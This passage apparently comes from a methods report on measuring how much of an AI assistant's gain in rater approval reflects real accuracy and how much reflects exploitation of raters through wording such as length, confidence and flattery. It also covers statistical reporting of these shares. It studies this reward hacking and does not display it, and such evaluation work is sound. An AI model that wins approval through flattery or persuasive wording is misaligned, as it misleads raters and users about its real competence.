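| Accuracy | 50% to 55%, a rise of 5.0 points (3.1 to 6.9) |
| Competence term | 1.75 points (1.1 to 2.4); 1.5 or 2.0 with the other weights |
| Correct-approval term | 2.6 points (0.9 to 4.3), about 1.6 of them traced to wording |
| False-approval term | 7.1 points (5.0 to 9.3), about 4.75 of them traced to wording |
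| Features tracked | Length, confidence, headings, lists, flattery |
| Unexplained remainder | 3.4 points: 1.05 from correct answers and 2.4 from wrong ones |

The remainder is the rise in approval that came from neither greater accuracy nor the wording removed in the rewrite test. The 2.4 points from wrong answers still count as exploitation because the auditors ruled out a change in the kinds of error, but nobody has identified the feature responsible. The 1.05 points from correct answers remain unclassified.

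The list of features should include those the developer did not set out to change and those that showed no effect. If 20 features did not change and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed at the 5% level. The free software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for a similar problem in comparisons between models, and it applies the correction to every comparison, not just those someone chooses to report.

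A headline percentage is tempting but often misleading. With 250 questions, the false-approval term is 62% of the gain, but the interval runs from roughly 27% to 97%. With 2,000 questions, it runs from about 50% to 74%. A report should give points and ranges instead of a single percentage in any of these situations:

- The interval for the total gain comes close to zero, so that small changes in the total greatly change every share.
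- Some terms are negative. If accuracy falls while approval rises, exploitation can exceed 100% of the gain.
- A term changes sign with the choice of weights, or two reasonable standards of competence give very different results.
- The reference measure may make different errors on the two versions, and nobody has checked.
- The correct-approval term is large and no test has classified it.
- The methods conflict and the next test has not been run.

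*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* similarly recommends weakening claims based on corrected judge scores when the diagnostics look bad, instead of looking for the estimator with the most favourable result. For this assistant, a defensible claim is that accuracy rose by about 5 points and that most of the 11.5-point rise in approval came from the raters' errors, with a best estimate of 8.7 to 9.75 points before accounting for sampling error.
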